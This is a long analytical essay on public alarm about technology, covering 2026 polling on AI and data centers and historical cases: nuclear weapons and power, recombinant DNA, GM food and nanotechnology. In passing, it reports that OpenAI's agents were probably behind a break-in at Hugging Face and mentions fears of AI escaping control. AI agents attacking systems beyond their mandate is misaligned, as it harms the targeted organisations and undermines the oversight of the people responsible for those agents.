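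The longer trend suggests that experience with AI products has worried workers more than the break-in did. Gallup found that 13% of workers feared obsolescence in 2017. Fortune (2023) reported that the share rose seven points between 2021 and 2023, to 22%. ChatGPT came out during that period. The share then levelled off before rising another seven points between 2025 and 2026. Workers aged 18 to 44 are now much more worried than older ones (34% compared with 19%), although the two groups were about equally worried in 2017. Weak hiring for junior positions seems a more plausible explanation for this gap than the break-in, which gave younger workers no obvious extra reason to fear for their jobs.

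Other surveys show that worry was already high, or growing, before July. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (2026) found that 38% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 25% in August 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. A YouGov poll in May found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov found 65% weeks later, so the same company's results can differ by six points without any obvious cause.

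The choice of starting year can also create an apparent trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, so young people do seem to have changed their minds.

### What else changed in 2026

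Other news in the months around the break-in could also have affected opinion. The United States was at war with Iran and in the middle of an election campaign. Inflation reached 3.7% in September, and petrol cost 34% more than a year earlier, according to UA.NEWS's *74% of Americans Are Dissatisfied with the Economy* (2026). AI models also improved, and more people saw what they could do at work.

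Expensive petrol gives voters a more urgent problem than AI, which would lower AI's rank among their priorities, but it could also make them angrier about anything that might raise their electricity bills, including data centers. A poll may therefore show no change even if the break-in had an effect, because something else cancelled it out.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem when a surprise happens during a survey. They compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after it, since little else will have changed in a few days. Annenberg's second survey narrowly missed such an opportunity because it ended on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and one day before OpenAI found that its agents were probably behind it.

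The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys give a good picture of opinion just before the news. The center asked people how much they had heard about AI, which is closer to a measure of attention than most questions in these polls. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer, so attention to AI in general was high but not rising in the months when opposition to data centers grew quickly.

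### Why data centers became a political target

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes protests in dozens of states and pauses on permits for large data centers in New York and Texas. The survey found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, which is unlikely to be chance because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 17 points. A change in who answered does not explain the rise, since opposition grew by about the same amount among the 1,241 people who took part both times. Strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%. Opposition rose slightly more among Republicans (15 points) than among Democrats (12 points), although Democrats remained more opposed.

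Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March, before most of this increase, 71% of Americans surveyed opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

The level of opposition depends a good deal on the question. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which only 28% opposed a new data center in their area and 37% were in favour. Annenberg found 49% opposed in the spring, compared with 71% in Gallup's poll, but Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost the same as in Gallup's poll. By the summer this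 share had risen to 81%. The Politico result is still an outlier, perhaps because of its wording or because many people had not yet heard about data centers.

In the Politico poll, support for the data center fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 a month to people's energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support more than the next $45 did. Many people seem to object to paying anything for a technology company's building, even when they could afford it.

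Data centers also give people something they can do. Residents who dislike a proposed data center can attend a public hearing and ask the local council to refuse a permit, whereas there is no obvious official to complain to about superintelligence. If the council is closely divided, a few dozen angry neighbours may decide the result. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that people organise most readily when a policy would place heavy burdens on a small group. A data center's noise and strain on the water supply fall mostly on the people nearby, while the benefits go to the company and to AI users everywhere.

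This may let data center disputes escape the third stage of Downs's cycle, in which people lose enthusiasm because a solution turns out to be expensive. Neighbours who stop a local data center lose little except some potential tax revenue and jobs. Most of the burden falls on AI users elsewhere, who get slower or more expensive services and don't attend the local hearing. A general slowdown of AI would be different if people had to give up tools they use every day. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, but the question didn't mention anything respondents would have to give up.

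CBS News reports that Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, both made data centers central to their campaigns. This doesn't show that the issue won them their elections. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed them and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

### Whether the opposition is really about AI

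Most opponents do not mention AI when they explain their opposition. In April, Gallup asked people for their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other economic costs. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

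Annenberg's results also suggest that opinions on data centers and on AI are partly separate. People who had not used AI in the past month were much more pessimistic than heavy users about its effect on the country, yet the two groups opposed data centers at similar rates (64% and 60%). Views of AI also did not worsen during the months when opposition to data centers rose 12 points, which suggests that growing fear of AI did not cause the rise.

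The two spring polls also provide weak evidence that AI may not be the main objection to data centers. Gallup told respondents that the data center would support AI, while Annenberg asked only about "new data centers". If AI were the main objection, mentioning it should have increased opposition, but the results were almost the same among respondents with a preference. The evidence is weak because many people already know what the new data centers are for.

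Other evidence points towards AI as a reason for the opposition. The CBS News exit polls linked opposition to a local data center with a low opinion of AI. In October ABC News reported that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the United States. People who only wanted to protect their own neighbourhoods would have no reason to oppose distant data centers, so this finding doesn't fit Gallup's description of the public's attitude as "not in my backyard".

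The reasons people give for opposing a project may also understate their worry about AI. A council can reject a project because of its effect on the water supply, but probably not because a model trained there might one day escape human control. Residents who want a project rejected will therefore talk about water, and may give a pollster the same reason out of habit.

Adults under 30 are the most opposed to local data centers, at 70%, although few of them own a home that could lose value. They are also unusually pessimistic about AI. But 67% of them expect AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over, so environmental concern could explain much of their opposition even if they don't fear losing control of AI.

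Most of the opposition to data centers seems to be about resources, bills and the local area, though dislike of AI adds to it. Little of the evidence concerns advanced AI risk in particular. Someone with a low opinion of AI may be thinking of jobs or fake videos. Pollsters could separate these motives by describing the same data center to everyone, with the same water and electricity use, and telling each person at random that it would train advanced AI, run ordinary chatbots or store bank records. If fear of advanced AI matters, opposition should be highest among people told that it would train advanced AI.

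A company could satisfy many of a data centre's neighbours by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water, or by building somewhere else, but none of this would make the AI models running there any safer. Local opposition could still slow AI by making computing power scarcer. Some people who worry about extinction would welcome that, but the delay would be a side effect of a dispute about local impacts.

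### Whether attention has lasted

In the CBS exit polls in November, more than three months after the break-in, over half of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote. But opposition to data centers had grown before July and is mostly about other things, so the polls are weak evidence of whether people still thought about rogue agents.

The September warnings had reached people by the time of the Reuters/Ipsos poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll of September 18–21, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% thought it would be bad. To find out whether this mood lasted, pollsters would have to repeat these questions after several quiet weeks,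 but news from AI companies has made quiet weeks rare. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and at the end of the month announced both a delay to its next model and a new attack on encryption.

In Downs's terms, the public in the autumn of 2026 looked alarmed but had not yet faced much of the cost of acting. If interest fades, his account suggests looking at what lasting changes the alarm produced. The *Exxon Valdez* disaster led to a law that still makes tanker owners pay for spills. By the end of November, the Hugging Face break-in had led to a voluntary agreement at the White House, and the most forceful official action against the industry was two pauses on building permits.

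## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Americans have gone through three waves of alarm about nuclear weapons since 1945. Between the waves they paid little attention to the subject, even while the arsenals grew. Opposition to nuclear power began to spread years before any large accident and lasted longer than the waves of alarm about weapons. People in the AI debate use both histories as precedents. The Statement on AI Risk mentions nuclear war alongside extinction from AI, and some writers on AI safety expect an AI accident to change opinion the way the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant did.

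### The atomic scientists' campaign

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb were the first to warn about it. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, describes how, from 1943, many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American bomb programme, became less afraid of a German bomb and more afraid of what would follow the war. In June 1945, a group in Chicago under the physicist James Franck warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. Their report was secret, so the public heard about the bomb and its dangers only after Hiroshima.

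The scientists then formed a federation and took their case to the public. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) reports that they stressed that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. They proposed international control of atomic energy. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists included physicists who had supported the bombing of Hiroshima and some who had opposed it. The historian Donald Strickland, quoted by APS, called the movement "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history".

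Atomic scientists set out to frighten people. The chemist Harold Urey opened a January 1946 article in *Collier's* with "I write this to frighten you", as the historian Paul Boyer recounts in *Fallout* (1998). *Reader's Digest* published an account of an imaginary attack that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. The office manager of the Chicago scientists' group advised a speaker to "scare them a little". The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought appealing to fear was a mistake and wanted more emphasis on what countries could achieve by cooperating.

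Eberhart (1947) reports that in surveys from the summer of 1946, 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb. Half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of the unworried gave the absence of a threat as the reason. Most said that they couldn't do anything about it, that they were too busy, or that it was somebody else's job. One person knew the bomb could wipe out cities but said, "I let the government worry about it."

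The scientists had less success in persuading the public to support international control. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for, and those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb. Most of these opponents had just told the interviewer that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon, as the scientists had warned, but they still wanted to protect the secret.

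Boyer argues that the campaign backfired because it taught people that the bomb was terrifying but not that negotiation was the way out, so they wanted more bombs than the Russians had. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign, came to the same view in 1951, writing that "scientists have frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". That view is hard to reconcile with Eberhart's figures, which show that half the public wasn't worried at the campaign's height. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 and the Korean War would have frightened people anyway. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) partly blames the scientists for not fully supporting their own campaign. The Soviet Union also rejected the American plan for international control, and American public opinion could hardly have prevented that.

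The scientists influenced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission instead of the army, although Boyer thinks civilian control was largely an appearance. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says the public generally supported the scientists in the fight over control. Many of the scientists were exhausted by 1947 and went back to their laboratories, and by 1950 the movement had lost most of its influence on opinion. *Nuclear Protest Movements* credits the early protesters with a less visible success: helping to attach a stigma to the bomb that made it harder for governments to use again.

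AI developers often compare themselves with the atomic scientists, and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The comparison fails in some important ways. The atomic scientists had no product to sell, and nobody could doubt that the weapon they warned about worked, because it had already destroyed two cities. Inspectors can also look for the uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires and the large plants that produce it, whereas software is much easier to copy and hide.

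### Fallout and the test ban

The second wave of alarm began with fallout from nuclear weapons tests. In 1954 American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. Japanese fishermen 85 miles away fell ill, and one died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the following year. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, was appearing in wheat and milk. Scientists such as Linus Pauling and Barry Commoner warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage, while federal officials played down the danger.

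*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the campaign that followed. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957 and recruited celebrities. Its best-known advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, an author whose baby-care advice millions of parents followed, frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". In 1961 some 50,000 women demonstrated in sixty cities. Novels and films about nuclear war sold well, and President Eisenhower's cabinet discussed the harm one of them, *On the Beach*, might do. His civil defence director complained that it made people feel too hopeless to prepare.

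The government also frightened people. It ran air-raid drills in schools, and after President Kennedy called for fallout shelters in 1961, it printed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the fear came from the activists' campaign, though Boyer thinks the campaign clearly increased opposition to testing. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to tests.

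In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Boyer argues that public fear played a crucial part in the agreement, which is the clearest case of attention to nuclear weapons producing a policy. But the treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to reduce the danger of war. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, though the later tests were all underground. That comparison exaggerates the increase, because the earlier period includes almost three years without testing. Still, the arms-control specialist Bernard Feld concluded that the treaty had been an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

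### The quiet years

Public attention collapsed almost as soon as the treaty took effect. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, got 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The polls from before and after show how far the issue fell:

| Year | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Are you worried about the bomb? | A quarter worried |
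| 1959 | Most urgent national problem | 64% "War (especially nuclear war)" |
| 1965 | Most urgent national problem | 16% war |
| 1969 | Two or three most important national problems | 2% danger of nuclear war |
| Early to mid-1980s | Support for a mutual freeze on nuclear arms | 77% in favour |

The figures for 1959 and 1969 are not strictly comparable. The earlier category covered war of any kind, while by 1969 anyone thinking of war could name Vietnam, as 63% did. The fall to 16% in 1965 is better evidence, and the danger was growing at the time by at least one measure. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 30,000 by 1980. A 1972 agreement limited the number of missiles but allowed each to carry more warheads, up to sixteen on some American missiles.

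The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this indifference "psychic numbing". He thought people could not face the end of everything that might outlive them, so they deadened their feelings about it. Boyer finds the idea suggestive but objects that it applies equally to every year since 1945, so it can't explain why people were alarmed in 1959 and calm in 1969. He makes the same objection to those who blame the influence of the Pentagon and weapons makers.

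Boyer prefers explanations that fit the dates. Treaties gave an appearance of progress. Once the tests were underground, there were no mushroom clouds to film. Officials promoted peaceful atomic power, and strategists argued that huge arsenals made war less likely because neither side could survive starting one. Above all, people were dying every day in Vietnam. Even SANE turned its attention to the war. At a board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were worn out.

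Some of this calm was reasonable. The danger depends on the likelihood of war as well as the number of weapons, and Boyer accepts that war probably became less likely after 1963. Once each side could destroy the other, extra warheads also made less difference than the first few thousand had. But the weapons could still have killed hundreds of millions of people, and a drop from 64% to 16% in six years looks too steep to be explained entirely by a lower chance of war.

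### The freeze

In 1980 American peace groups began to unite behind a nuclear freeze, a proposal that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace Magazine traces the movement's revival to the end of the Vietnam War, renewed tension with the Soviet Union and fear of contamination from nuclear power plants. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration also increased support for the freeze by talking about moving city dwellers to small towns in a crisis, and one at the Pentagon said everyone would survive a nuclear war "with enough shovels". In November 1982 voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot.

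In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of what ordinary Americans thought. In one local survey, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and nationally about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and most did nothing about it. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who knows she has a one-third chance of dying and goes on with her normal life. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze was 77%, the same as support for a halt to nuclear testing in 1959. Activists' views were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's, but unlike most people, they thought about nuclear war often and believed they could help prevent it.

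In November 1983 the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Researchers ran dozens of studies of its effects. People thought about nuclear war more for several weeks, including people who had not watched, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film. They became gloomier about whether anyone would survive. But their opinions on arms control and defence spending did not change, and there was no flood of letters to Congress or the White House. As agenda-setting research would predict, the film affected how much people thought about nuclear war far more than it affected their opinions on it.

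The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a freeze in 1983, but the superpowers never adopted one. In March of that year, Reagan announced a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which became known as Star Wars. Boyer thinks it weakened the campaign considerably by offering frightened people a different way to feel safe. Public alarm was fading by the middle of the decade. In 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap all their medium-range land-based missiles, and historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Peace Magazine gives it a lot. Boyer puts more weight on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to end the Cold War. The movement had passed its peak before either side cut its arsenal, so any large influence it had must have come through politicians who remembered the protests.

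### Nuclear power before the accidents

In the 1950s the press treated nuclear power as a marvel. Eisenhower presented his Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, and a year later the head of the federal Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Glenn Seaborg, who became its head in 1961, was still promising a "junkless society" in the late 1960s. The coverage was so favourable that when part of the fuel melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in October 1966, the national press barely covered it.

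*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, by Gamson and Modigliani, traces coverage of nuclear power from 1945 to the 1980s in television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns. It sorts the coverage into "packages", each made up of a central idea about what is at stake and the images and catchphrases that go with it. The "progress" package presents critics as people afraid of the future. In "runaway", we have built something we can't control, and in "devil's bargain", we get real benefits now and terrible consequences later. "Public accountability" blames companies and officials who hide things from the public. The progress package had almost no competition until the 1970s, when the others became common.

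In "Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power" (1989), William Gamson and Andre Modigliani treated news coverage and public opinion as two parallel systems in which people make sense of an issue. They argued that people draw on their own experience and on conversation as well as the media. This helps to explain why polls on nuclear power can be confusing. Someone who sees nuclear power as a devil's bargain may tell one pollster that she supports it and another that she opposes it, depending on whether the question brings to mind its benefits or its dangers.

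Counting packages in the news can miss opponents who are active for years before journalists notice them. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* applied a similar method to the opponents' own rhetoric and found distinct packages in each period from 1945 on. Some of this rhetoric did not appear in media coverage. In the early 1960s, for example, residents of Bodega Bay in California stopped a nuclear plant from being built on an earthquake fault.

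Insiders were again among the early critics. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at one of the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories, said the commission's radiation limits would allow thousands of cancer deaths. Three engineers resigned from General Electric's reactor division in 1976 because they thought the plants were unsafe. The companies insisted the plants were safe. The historian Spencer Weart argues in *Nuclear Fear* that some of the anxiety about reactors came from the bomb, and that people who had stopped thinking about missiles transferred their fear to reactors. That would explain why opposition to reactors grew while interest in weapons was low, but the rise of the environmental movement around 1970 would explain it too, and it's hard to see what evidence could distinguish the two explanations.

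In the mid-1970s, polls found that about six in ten Americans still wanted more nuclear plants, and in 1976 voters in seven states rejected limits on them. But utilities were already ordering fewer. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who defended nuclear power, writes in a Hoover Institution essay that orders reached nearly fifty a year in 1973–74 and then suddenly fell, which he blames on the environmental movement. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand after the oil crisis must have mattered too, because they made new plants harder to pay for and less necessary.

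### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments, and about half the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear harm to health, but more than 100,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how journalists interpreted the accident in terms of runaway technology and public accountability, then looked for bad management and faulty construction at other plants.

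Fuel melted at both Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island, but Three Mile Island received much more press attention. This was partly because the accident was more serious and drove people from their homes. By 1979, reporters also had critics they could call and could fit an accident into an existing story about nuclear power.

The Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island. The explosion and the radiation sickness that followed killed about 30 people within months, and estimates of eventual cancer deaths run from a few thousand to many more. Chernobyl strengthened the frames that Three Mile Island had made familiar. By the mid-1980s most Americans opposed building more nuclear plants.

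These accidents changed policy. After Three Mile Island, American regulators stopped issuing licences for about a year and required better training and emergency plans, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country closed its reactors. The effect on new construction in the United States is less clear. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, pointed out in 1983 that utilities had ordered no new plants since Three Mile Island, although most scientific experts still supported the technology. The journalist Henry Fairlie, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), blamed frightening news coverage for the paralysis. But orders had collapsed about five years before the accident. The accident made it harder for the industry to recover, a smaller effect than Fairlie describes.

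### Whether more coverage creates more opposition

The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed in the early 1980s that the amount of coverage matters more than its tone. When the press heavily covers a dispute over a technology, the public turns against the technology, even if each story gives both sides equal space. People probably take disagreement between experts as a sign that the technology's safety is in doubt, and prefer to be safe when they can't settle the question themselves. On this view, an industry is better off with no coverage of a dispute than with balanced coverage.

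Mazur's evidence was that opposition to technologies such as nuclear power rose when coverage increased and fell when it declined. In 1994 he told readers of his journal that there was "considerable documentation" of this, the Los Angeles Times reported. But Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, notes that Mazur had measured the public's reaction only indirectly, for example by the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. This is a serious problem, because a large demonstration is itself news. If 20,000 people march on a reactor, coverage and measured opposition will both rise that year even if no reader changes her mind.

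Gutteling compared news content with public reactions, using data on biotechnology, and found no support for the hypothesis. Biotechnology may differ from nuclear power, which was linked to nuclear weapons, so this result alone doesn't disprove the hypothesis. Evidence from France is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because it concerns nuclear power itself. Opposition there rose after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan but soon fell again. When nuclear power then became a heavily covered issue in the presidential campaign, support for it rose. Coverage seems to raise opposition only in some circumstances, perhaps when the technology is unfamiliar or the news is about an accident.

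Three Mile Island is the favourite example of those who expect an AI accident to work as a "warning shot", a failure bad enough to alarm everyone without being a catastrophe. By the time of that accident in 1979, though, opponents of nuclear power had spent a decade making their case, and reactor sales had already collapsed. A federal agency could also refuse a reactor a licence or shut it down, whereas no American agency licenses AI models.

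## Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and the year 2000 computer problem

Biologists, nanotechnology researchers and programmers each raised doubts about their own work before it had done much harm, and the public reacted differently each time. The biologists' warning about genetic engineering set off a fierce argument that died down after about two years. Few people heard about the nanotechnology researchers' worries. The programmers' warning about the year 2000 problem led to hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on repairs, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. The most lasting opposition was to genetically modified food in Europe, where companies had offered reassurance instead of warnings.

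### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually copied the result, called recombinant DNA, inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a new gene might spread from a laboratory to the general population.

Scientists who discussed the possible hazards of recombinant DNA at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into them. In July 1974 the academy's committee, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, responded with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make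 toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked for official guidelines and an international meeting.

The letter acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay worthwhile research. Several signers did this kind of work themselves, so the pause would delay their own research too. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The narrow request probably helped, because researchers could easily tell whether an experiment was on the list.

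In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and reporters. The scientists agreed to resume most genetic engineering experiments, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more tightly sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes how these rules became the model for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research.

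### Whether openness earned trust

Berg argued in 2008 that Asilomar had won the public's trust because the people who pointed out the risks were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments. This fits the finding that speakers are more believable when they argue against their own interest.

Critics think the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem narrowly to avoid outside control. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* begins by limiting the subject to scientific progress and "potential biohazards". The organisers had left out biological weapons and changes to human genes. If the only problem is how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, biologists are the obvious people to solve it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Many biologists later lobbied against federal laws on their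 research, and Congress passed none.

Both readings can be right, since a scientist may sincerely fear an accident and also want to keep politicians out of her laboratory. The narrow agenda also had a practical defence, because researchers could soon test whether the bacteria would escape, while editing human embryos was decades away. But the people who decided which questions could wait had a conflict of interest, since the answers might restrict their own work.

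The agreement at Asilomar did not satisfy people who lived near the laboratories, which strengthens the critics' case. In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An exposé in a local weekly helped prompt the city council to hold hearings on June 23 and July 7, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the hearings, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know their abbreviations.

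The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required the two strictest of the NIH's four levels of containment, The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports. It later extended the moratorium by three months and set up a review board of residents. The city manager chose people with no research experience in biology, including a physician and a nun who worked as a nurse. A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) shows that he rejected the idea of filling the board with supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. Its members agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under rules adapted from the NIH's.

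In February 1977 the council wrote those rules into law. Even Vellucci voted for them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. Public attention then faded. Nobody had fallen ill, tests suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in people, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines. McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using* that the review board did not meet again until the council revived it in November 1980, after the company Biogen announced plans for a local factory.

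Cambridge is good evidence that an open process can calm a dispute, but the council had forced that process on the scientists. The neighbours had learned from the biologists' own warning that there was something to fear, and a board with no stake in the research was then more credible than the biologists in saying the danger was manageable. According to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), scientists credit the hearings with making Cambridge a global centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would surely have attracted companies anyway, but clear rules probably helped, especially since they also covered private research that the NIH did not fund.

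### Modified food in Europe

European shoppers first encountered genetic engineering in products that companies called safe, and initially many did not object. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a cheap tomato paste labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes, and it sold well. Later that year American soya arrived in Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed, so shoppers could not easily tell whether they were eating modified soya. In 1998 Monsanto, the American company that had developed the modified soya, ran newspaper advertisements in Britain about the technology's safety and benefits. That autumn a pollster working for the company warned in a memo, which soon leaked, that public support was collapsing.

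The Eurobarometer, a survey for the European Commission, recorded the change. The figures show support for modified food among people with a definite view:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 47% | 63% |
| France | 54% | 35% | 30% |
| Greece | 49% | 19% | 24% |

Supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from late 1998 until 2004. British support had largely recovered by 2002, perhaps because the dispute was no longer on the front pages, while French activists were still making news by destroying test crops.

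European distrust of genetically modified food is weak evidence that warnings earn trust and reassurance destroys it, because American shoppers heard similar reassurances from the same companies and mostly ate the food without complaint. Europeans had a particular reason for doubt. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe despite "mad cow disease", and in March 1996 they had to admit that the disease had probably infected people. Modified soya also mainly benefited farmers, so shoppers had little reason to accept even a small risk.

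The companies' reassurances about health were probably right, as scientific academies have since found no evidence that the approved foods are less safe than ordinary ones. But the reassurances did not persuade people who distrusted the companies. In 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, conceded that many people had taken the company's confidence for arrogance. Admitting uncertainty earlier might have helped, but no large company tried it in the European dispute, so there is no evidence from that dispute that it would have.

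### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Like AI, it once prompted warnings that it might end life on Earth. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that copied themselves until they had consumed all living things. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a wider audience in a magazine article in 2000. But leading chemists argued that such machines were impossible, and by 2004 Drexler was saying that nobody needed to build machines that could copy themselves out of control. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, have endorsed the warning about extinction from AI.

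Researchers in the field had more ordinary worries. In the summer of 2007, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post (*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, 2007). They chose the scientists from a list of about 1,000 of the most cited.

The scientists were more optimistic about the benefits, and the public was more worried about five of the seven risks listed: loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, use by terrorists, an arms race, job losses and self-replicating robots. The scientists worried more about new health problems and pollution. More than 30% of them feared the health problems, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% feared the pollution, compared with 15%, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment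 impacts worry scientists*. About one in twenty scientists and one in ten members of the public saw a risk from self-replicating robots, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009).

The difference on health is large enough to take seriously. The 5-point difference on pollution is close to what chance could produce, since its margin of error is about 4.7 points. Even on health, most scientists did not express concern. Scheufele stressed that the scientists were saying the research had not been done, a much milder warning than saying the products were dangerous.

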